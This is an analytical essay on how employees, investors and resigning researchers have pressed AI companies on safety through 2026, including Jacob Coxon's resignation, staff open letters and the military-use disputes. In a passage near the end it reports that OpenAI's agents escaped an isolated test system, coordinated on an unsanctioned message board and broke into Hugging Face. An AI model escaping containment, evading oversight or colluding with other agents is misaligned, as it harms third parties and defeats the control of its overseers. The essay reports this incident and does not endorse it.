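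Investors in AI companies mostly hold shares, which the company never has to repay. An investor who wants to leave has to sell to somebody else, and the company keeps the original investment. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, had invested about $500 million in the company before FTX collapsed. In 2024, FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the entire stake to new shareholders for about $1.3 billion. The sale had no effect on Anthropic's finances, and neither would a sale by a shareholder who left on principle.

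Refusing to buy new shares is closer to what the banks did, since AI companies need fresh capital for computing power. But a refusal has very little effect during a boom, when enough others want to invest, and has the most effect when other investors are nervous. Suppose a company wants $30 billion and investors offer $60 billion. If a fund withdraws a $2 billion offer over safety concerns, the company still raises all it wants. It would fall short only if investors withdrew more than half of the money on offer. If investors had offered only $31 billion, the same fund could leave the company $1 billion short.

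### What AI investors have done

No major investor in a frontier AI company is publicly known to have sold its stake or refused to invest more because of safety concerns. Musk is perhaps the nearest case. He stopped funding OpenAI when he broke with the other founders, but the dispute was at least as much about control as about safety. His withdrawal made OpenAI more dependent on commercial investment, which he says he objected to. OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion soon afterward.

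Some investors have disagreed in public and kept their shares. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which would have applied to Anthropic. After the OpenAI crisis he warned that the world should not rely on voluntary governance schemes like OpenAI's. Tallinn used voice without exit, and his criticism is more credible because a pause could have cost him money. If he had left, he would have lost his access to the company, and a less worried investor would have taken his place.

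Investors who have pressured AI companies have usually wanted less conflict. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which threatened Anthropic's business with every firm that also worked for the military. Some of its investors privately pushed to calm the dispute. Anthropic went to court instead of giving up its two limits, and its investors did not abandon it. The episode suggests that large shareholders will tolerate a costly stand on principle while the company is growing fast, but that they are likely to push for less conflict when a safety policy becomes expensive.

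Shareholders in listed companies can also put proposals to a vote. In December 2023, about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft's annual meeting supported a request for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. Two months later, more than a third of the votes at Apple's meeting supported a request for a report on how the company used AI. Both proposals failed, and they would have required only disclosure. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes, so they can defeat any proposal.

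Anthropic's planned listing would give outside shareholders more information but not much more control, because an independent trust elects most of its directors. US law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the main risks, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a warning that the company will not slow down on its own. Only people who have read and accepted that warning will buy shares. Securities regulators could still act if the disclosures turned out to be false.

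A withdrawal on the South African model would more likely come from a company that supplies computing power as well as money. OpenAI could replace a shareholder in a day, but in November 2023 it ran on Microsoft's machines and could not have moved elsewhere quickly. As Sutskever said at the trial, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer". Microsoft had two reasons not to use that leverage for safety. It earned revenue from every hour OpenAI used its machines, and Nadella most feared that weekend that the staff would go to a competitor.

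## Employees who resigned with public warnings

Most employees of AI companies have far less leverage than a founder or a large investor, but they know how the company works and are freer to describe it once they leave. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak about the dangers of AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that Hinton had once thought general AI was decades away, and that he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

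Hinton said when he left that Google had acted very responsibly, and he was not protesting against the company. His exit is therefore better seen as a model for later public resignations than as the first of them.

### Who resigned, and over what

These are the best-known employees who did publicly explain their exit as a protest or a warning:

| Person | Role | When they left | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
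| William Saunders | Safety researcher, OpenAI | February 2024 | He later compared OpenAI's priorities to those of the Titanic's builders |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | April 2024 | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AI reached human level |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy researcher, OpenAI | May 2024 | She wanted better decision-making, accountability and transparency |
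| Jan Leike | Co-leader of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, OpenAI | October 2024 | He wanted to publish freely, and thought no frontier company was ready |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril", and values too rarely govern actions |
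| Zoë Hitzig | Researcher, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT would tempt OpenAI to exploit what users confide |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic were both racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence |

Some of these objections are much more specific than others. Hitzig resigned over OpenAI's decision to test adverts, on the day the tests began, and explained why in an essay for The New York Times. According to NE Herald's *World in peril*, Sharma's note described dangers well beyond AI, and many readers had to guess that compromises on safety lay behind his exit. A company can answer an objection like Hitzig's by changing a product, but it is hard to say what Anthropic could have done to satisfy Sharma.

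Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of attacking OpenAI, but he still belongs on the list because he gave up his post and criticised the company's leaders. John Schulman made the same move that August but doesn't belong on the list, because he said he was not leaving for lack of support for safety research. Lichtenberg counts Ilya Sutskever's exit from OpenAI as safety-motivated, but Sutskever made no public objection when he left.

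Nobody has published a full count of such resignations. The closest figure is an estimate by Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI, and that only about 16 remained. He described those who left as giving up one by one, without coordination. Krueger said she had given notice a few hours before she heard that Leike and Sutskever were leaving, which fits that description.

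The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67% of its recruits for two years, against 78% at Google DeepMind and 80% at Anthropic. Losing nearly half of a team within months is much faster turnover than at any of these companies overall, but OpenAI had dissolved Leike's team, which would have led some people to leave whatever they thought of the company.

The same figures suggest that few people who leave protest publicly. If a third of the roughly 770 people at OpenAI in November 2023 left over the next two years, a dozen public objectors would be about 5% of those who left, below the 8.7% that Weisband and Franck found among American officials. The comparison is very rough, because SignalFire's rate describes new recruits and the number of objectors is a guess, but it doesn't support the idea that AI researchers are unusually quick to denounce their employers.

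### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and acquires most of its general ability. He wrote that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, and that no private company should be deciding to start the final stage of the race. The blogger paddo (2026) goes through the thread post by post in *I Agree With Jacob*.

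In the third post he said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but "express fear privately". He was accusing them of preference falsification. His colleagues could check this claim unusually easily because each of them knew what people said at work, whereas most could not have checked a claim about a secret safety test.

In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He expected it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped justify pressing on.

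Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees have to stay for six before any of their equity vests. paddo cites two accounts of a shorter stay, a report that he joined in July and critics' figure of six weeks. On a typical four-year schedule, an eighth of the grant would vest after six months, so he probably gave up a large sum by not waiting a little longer. Someone who cared only about attention would have had good reason to wait.

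He kept his equity in OpenAI, which weakens the claim that he sacrificed everything. It also makes his proposal more credible, because a ban on improving models would presumably lower OpenAI's value.

His job also affects how colleagues should interpret his resignation. Coxon had spent his career making models more capable, so his objection was less predictable than those of the safety researchers who had been resigning with warnings for two years and, on Lohmann's account, more informative. But he quit within months of joining, so he may have had doubts when he arrived, and his colleagues had little time to find out whether he was a moderate.

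### The colleagues who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan for superintelligence that was clearly on track. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Two members of OpenAI's safety staff also wrote that the companies should slow down, according to paddo.

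When earlier employees resigned with public warnings, people still at the company mostly stayed silent. These endorsements carried some risk, since the employees used their own names and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. They confirmed Coxon's report of what his colleagues believed, but not that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. Hubinger added that the company was trying its best.

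Marks's remark about seniority is notable because senior people also have the largest rewards for staying and the most influence to lose. If he is right, rank is a poor guide to who will leave, and junior staff who look content may just know less.

Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views after a day and 169 million by September 13, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation post and about a million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can account for several views.

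paddo credits the endorsements, because they turned one man's claim into something closer to a disclosure. Lichtenberg gives more weight to timing. Several trackers found that American opinion turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in one survey were worried about their electricity bills rising. He also raises a less flattering possibility, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and it spreads whether or not it is true. The number of views is therefore no evidence that Coxon was more right than Hinton or Sharma.

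Sharma's resignation is the most useful comparison with Coxon's, because Sharma left the same company only seven months earlier and held a more senior post. But Coxon made a direct accusation, colleagues backed him, and The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before he posted. AI agents had also broken into another company that summer. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

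### What followed by December

In an essay published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day. Amodei told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

They agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban. Because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, Amodei also asked the government for a narrow waiver so that the companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver.

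President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and in late September signed an agreement with the companies. According to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), the agreement consists of voluntary steps and largely lets the companies police themselves. They can therefore drop a slowdown, as Google dropped its promise on weapons.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that on September 18 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed an antitrust suit against the companies that make them in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that when rivals agree to progress more slowly than competition would require, customers get less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to all of them asking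 Congress for rules.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also cite the staff letter of July 2026, signed by high-ranking employees from several companies, as an early sign of coordination. If a court accepted that argument, company lawyers would have a reason to discourage staff from speaking jointly with colleagues at rival companies, even to ask for government action. Class actions of this kind usually take years, so December was far too early for a ruling.

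Within about two days, Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell." Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development, but paddo notes that he had started before Coxon resigned. No pause had become law by December.

Coxon testified before the New York City Council on October 5, alongside Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. The hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent representatives. Coxon said the companies still moved fast and fixed things later, like start-ups, and that this approach suits a photo-sharing app but not a technology this powerful.

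When the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that even 1% would be unacceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". When the hearing ended, the Council was still considering rules that would require companies to disclose information about their AI tools, require a third party to approve AI systems used in the city, and allow whistleblowers to receive part of the fines that AI companies paid. Of the three, whistleblower rewards have the best evidence behind them, given what Dyck and colleagues found, but they would not have paid Coxon, who did not report a broken rule.

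OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access. Before Coxon resigned, the company had asked METR to investigate that summer's break-in, so the promise extended something it was already doing. The promise was also voluntary, and within weeks OpenAI was in a public dispute with three safety researchers it had fired.

### How much the resignation caused

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, the agents escaped their isolated system and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported the next month that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Coxon resigned after the break-in and that summer's pauses in training, and Amodei discussed the break-in at the start of his essay.

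The break-in probably did more than Coxon to bring about the New York hearing. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) presents the hearing as a response to a series of such incidents, some involving federal agencies. Coxon was a well-known witness whose name helped make a local hearing national news.

Amodei's essay also followed a long series of related statements. On June 4, Anthropic published a report on AI systems that help to build their successors, suggesting that the world might benefit from a slowdown if Anthropic's peers agreed and someone could enforce it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* considered the report more important than the company's quarrels with the government. Some of Anthropic's founders and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI then signed the July staff letter. Two days before Coxon's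 thread, Pachocki published a post in favour of slowing down.

The speed of the executives' response is the best evidence that Coxon mattered. Suppose that, after the summer's events, there was a 10% chance each week that the leading executives would jointly call for a slowdown. The chance of their doing so in any particular four days would be only about 6%, so it would be quite a coincidence if the resignation had nothing to do with it. But the chance that they would have done it at some point in the next twelve weeks is

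1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

On these invented numbers, Coxon could easily have determined when the executives spoke, but he had much less effect on whether they spoke at all. Even his effect on the timing is uncertain. Four chief executives responded within a day, which suggests that someone had made preparations beforehand, and Pachocki's post shows that people were already discussing the subject before Coxon resigned.

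The November elections also help explain the politicians' interest. Governors of both parties had begun to restrict data centres over the summer, and voters disliked the industry. Neither Cruz nor Sanders was up for re-election in 2026, but both had parties or allies to help. A resignation that might have passed unnoticed in 2024 came two months before the elections, when politicians were already looking for something to say about AI.

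Coxon probably made a public argument happen sooner than it otherwise would have, and before a wider audience. There is no good evidence that he changed what any company was willing to do.

### Do the warnings serve the industry?

Critics have for years accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising a product by calling it dangerously powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) repeats the charge and notes that the company suggested its slowdown days after filing confidentially to sell shares. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a different commercial motive. Investors may dislike a company that spends billions on an endless race, so its leaders would gain if everyone raced less. A third criticism is that established companies want rules that would keep newcomers out.

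Amodei answered the third version in an August post. He said that AI concentrated in a few hands through regulation or spread widely without it was a false choice, and that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Regulation in general does limit corporate power, but that doesn't show that the rules a company proposes would limit that company.

These criticisms fit executives much better than they fit Coxon. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because none of his equity there had vested. He also wrote in his thread that the warning was not a marketing stunt. Executives who exaggerated the danger to attract customers should sound more frightened in public than in private, but he reported the reverse. His colleagues' replies support him on this, though they too work for a company that benefits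 from a reputation for caution.

A sincere warning can still be good advertising. The difference is whether the speaker asks for something that would hurt the company. A call for a slowdown that begins only when every rival agrees requires very little of the company until then. At the New York hearing, the city's Public Advocate, Jumaane Williams, asked the companies which single guardrail they would resist the most (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). An honest answer would be more useful than general support for regulation.

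Others think Coxon claimed more than he could know. He had spent only months at Anthropic, and he worked on capabilities, not safety. But he was well placed to know what his colleagues said in private, and several of them confirmed his account. His claim that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly is weaker, because he had seen no compromise on safety there.

In New York he said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in extinction. His job gave him no way to know how likely extinction is, so this is a personal judgement, as is Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. Hubinger's figure, at least, is not unusual. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad from advances in AI, and 10% when the question was specifically about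 losing control of it. Surveys like this measure expert opinion, which may be wrong.

Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon frightened the public without telling anyone what to do about it. This is a little unfair because Coxon mentioned a temporary ban, but he did not explain who would impose it or how they would enforce it in China.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) raises the question of whether Coxon would have done more good by staying to raise his concerns internally. This objection is serious for Leike, who led a team and could argue for its share of computing power, but Coxon was a researcher in his fourth month and had little influence to give up. Hubinger and Marks may have needed Coxon to leave, since his exit gave them an occasion to speak, but their own posts carried weight because they had stayed.

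### Why earlier resignations changed less

The table scores the resignations on the same four conditions as the historical cases. Hinton is missing because he asked nothing of Google.

| Case | Control | Together | Outside body | Strain | Total | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety staff, 2024 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1½ | OpenAI dropped its threat to departing employees' equity |
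| Sharma, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | Nothing known |
| Hitzig, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing known |
| Coxon, 2026 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | Voluntary steps, mostly with other causes |

Coxon gets zero for acting together because his colleagues agreed with him but did not resign with him or threaten to. If their endorsements earned half a point, his total would be two. He gets half a point for an outside body because legislators listened to him, but he brought them no evidence of a broken rule. The OpenAI staff of 2024 also get half a point, mainly because whistleblowers took the exit agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

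The 2024 group produced the clearest result in the table with the most specific complaint, which was about exit terms that OpenAI could drop by changing its paperwork. Leike's complaint about safety resources challenged OpenAI's basic spending priorities, and the company disbanded his team. The contrast fits Near and Miceli's point that organisations are less likely to end a practice they depend on.

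The cases give less support to the earlier prediction that resignations endorsed by current staff should lead to more defections than equally costly resignations without endorsements. At least three people, including Benton, resigned publicly in the months after Coxon did. OpenAI lost about 14 of its 30 long-term safety staff in 2024, when far fewer current employees had openly backed the leavers. The two counts aren't really comparable, because most of the 14 left without a public protest and many were reacting to the same events. But they suggest that endorsements may encourage people to speak out more than to leave. Employees who see a senior colleague publicly agree with a critic and keep her job learn that they can object without resigning.

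All four cases score zero for control. Coxon's kind of work, pretraining, comes closest to being indispensable, because an AI company cannot build a stronger model without people who know how to do it. Anthropic could easily manage without one newcomer, but it would have had much more trouble if the whole pretraining team had left with him.

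## Open letters and pressure from current employees

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks kept their jobs at Anthropic after they publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon. Few employees will criticise their company alone and by name, but more will sign a letter alongside hundreds of colleagues. Since 2024, AI staff have written open letters demanding the freedom to criticise their employers, limits on military use, and a way for governments to slow AI development.

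### The freedom to criticise

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves, and that whistleblower law was little help because many of the risks were legal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

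1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. Staff will have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. Staff may raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

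Seven signers gave their names, but six of them had already left the company they were writing about. The seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees who signed all did so anonymously.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The criticism was accurate, but people who say they are bound to secrecy can't easily prove their case in public.

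The letter's direct results are hard to find. OpenAI had dropped its threat to vested equity less than two weeks earlier, after Vox published the company's documents. California's AI law later required large companies to provide an anonymous internal channel, which covers part of the second principle. No frontier company appears to have adopted all four principles.

Some Google DeepMind staff were still under a lifelong ban on criticism in November 2026. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a discussion group in which dozens of London employees talked about the clause. Many had signed it as a condition of employment. A court might not enforce it, but one employee said its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires,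 according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over DeepMind's military contracts, had published her employment agreement. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that because of her campaign the company is considering amending its older contracts too. So OpenAI and DeepMind both made concessions after someone published the wording of an agreement, whereas the thirteen signers had only described such agreements. A gag clause is embarrassing to defend once people can read it, and a company loses very little by removing it.

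### Military use

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to do without the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had refused to drop. Staff at both companies signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the demand, as Anthropic had.

A little over 200 people had signed the letter by the evening of February 26, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of the signatories withheld their names from the public, but the organisers, who did not work for any AI company, verified that every signatory was a current employee. By March 10 the total was nearly 900,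 and Fortune (2026) reports that some OpenAI and Google staff had also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. More than 100 Google AI employees made similar demands in a separate letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder.

The signers thought the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, and wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Their stated aim was "to create shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted in Reece, 2026). But the letter could only show staff what other staff wanted. The Pentagon's strategy depended on what each company's executives expected the other's executives to do, and employees could not promise anything on their behalf.

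Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on February 27 that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, but within two weeks OpenAI had agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, employees objected, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, left. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

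Google signed a similar deal in late April. Nearly 600 employees had opposed it in an open letter when news of the negotiations leaked, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number later reached about a thousand. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for some kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so the guarantee may be weaker than it looks.

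Staff dissent was one of several pressures on OpenAI. Its customers were also angry, and its chief executive had just promised the opposite. Google signed after OpenAI and xAI, and attracted less attention. Many of its employees did not know about the letter. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder.

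Google also had more at stake than in 2018. About a dozen of the more than 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter resigned. If each cost $5 million to replace, a figure invented for illustration, Google lost $60 million in a dispute over a contract initially worth about $9 million. If the thousand signers of 2026 resigned at the same rate, three would leave, at a cost of $15 million. Google's 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, and refusing the new terms might have led the Pentagon to blacklist Google as it had Anthropic. A company also worries about the people it will fail to recruit, but refusing would make financial sense only if many more people resigned than did over Maven.

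### Pacing the Frontier

The largest letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on July 28, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* expresses concern about AI systems that take over the work of building better AI systems. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would be used "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

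The letter is a request to prepare for a slowdown that may never happen. Some newsrooms, including ABC7 Los Angeles in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), reported it as a request to slow down now. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) described it correctly the same evening. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

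The letter had 1,134 signatures on July 28. Its site later showed 1,171, and Willison, in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 1,324 for August 2, by which time Ilya Sutskever had signed. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day, when it had 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed. That was about 3.8% of the 10,473 employees LinkedIn listed at the time. On the evening of July 28, the share was 9.8% at Anthropic and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, according to a tally reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. LinkedIn headcounts are crude and include salespeople and recruiters, so the share among researchers was probably higher. It was still far below the 97% of OpenAI's staff who demanded Altman's return in November 2023.

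The signers included much of the industry's scientific leadership. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed with his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, along with Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter. Altman was already receptive, saying in a podcast that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

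Mowshowitz points out that the drafters separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, avoided words like "pause", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcomes could be. This careful wording allowed people who disagreed on all of those points to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the result was "softpedaling". He objected especially to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented a technology that could kill everyone as a good thing in need of some care. Mowshowitz found this criticism too harsh, since stronger language would have lost signatures.

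| | Right to Warn, June 2024 | We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Freedom to criticise AI companies over risks | Refusal of two military uses | Government support for tools to pace AI development |
| Signers | 13, mostly former OpenAI staff | Nearly 900 at Google and OpenAI | More than 1,300 at several companies |
| Withheld their names | 4 of the 5 current employees | About half of the first 450 | 267 of the first 1,134 |
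| Leaders | Their own contracts were the target | Altman agreed, then signed a Pentagon deal | Several signed, and two companies endorsed it |
| Result | Little that can be traced to the letter | OpenAI said it would renegotiate parts of its deal; Google signed anyway | Official endorsements, but no binding commitment |

The share of signers who withheld their names roughly measures how risky they thought signing was. It fell from 80% of the current employees who signed in 2024 to about half in February 2026 and 24% that July. The first figure comes from only five people, and some signers may have wanted to hide from strangers online rather than their managers. Still, nearly a quarter of the July signers stayed anonymous even though they were asking for something their leaders publicly supported.

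### When the chief executive signs too

*Pacing the Frontier* was closer to joint lobbying by staff and management than to a revolt. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so an employee there who signed was hardly defecting. At OpenAI, the signers agreed with the chief scientist and with the company's official statement. Signers at Meta and Google went a little further than their employers, since Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, but they too signed alongside senior executives.

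A signature is good evidence of dissent only if people who don't dissent would be unlikely to give it. Suppose a fifth of a company's staff would support a slowdown even if their leaders opposed it. When the chief executive has signed a letter, perhaps 12% of these firm supporters and 9% of everyone else sign it too. The share of firm supporters among the signers is then

(0.2 × 0.12) / (0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.09) = 25%

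which is barely more than their share of the staff. Now suppose the chief executive opposes the letter, so only 8% of the firm supporters and 0.5% of the others sign. Firm supporters would make up 80% of the signers. The second letter would have about a fifth as many names, yet it would be much better evidence of dissent.

A signature on the real list revealed little about the signer's views. Coxon and Amodei both signed, but by September they were publicly disagreeing about how to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Vie McCoy also signed, but was "not in favor of stopping".

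A letter can create common knowledge even if its signers sacrifice little, because common knowledge depends on publicity. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Before July, a scientist at OpenAI might have suspected that Anthropic's founders wanted a way to slow down, without knowing whether the founders suspected the same of her colleagues. Afterwards, scientists at rival companies had seen each other's names on the statement. An employee could also bring up a slowdown at work by pointing to a document that her chief scientist had signed.

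But the letter made only the signatures common knowledge. Whether the signers also believe one another to be sincere depends on what they gave up or risked by signing, which for executives was very little. A company that hoped its rivals would slow down first could sign as easily as one that was ready to slow down itself. Ordinary engineers had less reason to be insincere, so their signatures may be more trustworthy, but engineers don't decide when to start training a model.

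The precedent is discouraging. Time reported that in May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* reproduces its preamble, which also mentions creating common knowledge. The signers' companies kept racing for the next three years. The signers of the 2026 letter at least asked a government to do something specific, but the voluntary agreement President Trump signed with the companies in September falls well short of the international effort requested in the letter.

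The letter also contributed to that summer's pauses in training, though the break-in at Hugging Face was a more pressing reason for them.

### Did staff change OpenAI's politics?

The best evidence that employees have changed a company's position comes from OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, backs Leading the Future, a network of political committees that launched in 2025 with $100 million. According to Fortune (2025), it opposes politicians it sees as holding back the AI industry. Attack of the Fanboy reports that Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million in 2025 and pledged another $25 million for 2026.

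Some OpenAI researchers criticised the network openly, and others spent money to oppose it. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current employees gave more than $215,000, or about $31,000 each on average, to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who favour stricter safety rules. The total was less than 1% of what Brockman had pledged, too little to threaten Leading the Future financially. But the donations were a stronger signal than signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, because the donors paid to oppose one of their bosses.

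By the end of September, Brockman had dropped the second donation. Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed an Illinois bill that would require transparency and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. A person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which suggests that the change was noticed in Washington.

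Each of these witnesses has an interest in the account they give. Employees would like the credit, and officials who preferred the old OpenAI may find it easier to blame its researchers than its executives. OpenAI admits to "a lot of debate" inside the company but says its positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources close to the companies add that executives were adapting anyway, because voters had turned against the industry, safety incidents were drawing scrutiny, and companies that had come to see some regulation as inevitable wanted to shape it.

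These explanations are partly compatible. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If so, staff influenced executives by being hard to replace, whether or not anyone protested. The political climate may also have made it easier for executives to give researchers what they wanted.

The case that employee pressure made a difference is strongest for Brockman's donation. Employees had objected to that particular network, the decision was his alone, and changing his mind saved him $25 million. Lovely's reconstruction of the dispute also supports this case. The state bills are weaker evidence, because by September any large AI company had reason to look cooperative. Comparing OpenAI with companies that faced the same voters but had quieter researchers could test this. If those companies shifted as far and as fast, OpenAI's researchers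 probably made little difference.

Anthropic's staff also seem to have influenced its dealings with the government. Curi reports that researchers there complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. These researchers helped hold their leaders to a position they had already taken, which is easier than persuading them to take a new one.

### Unions and refusals to work

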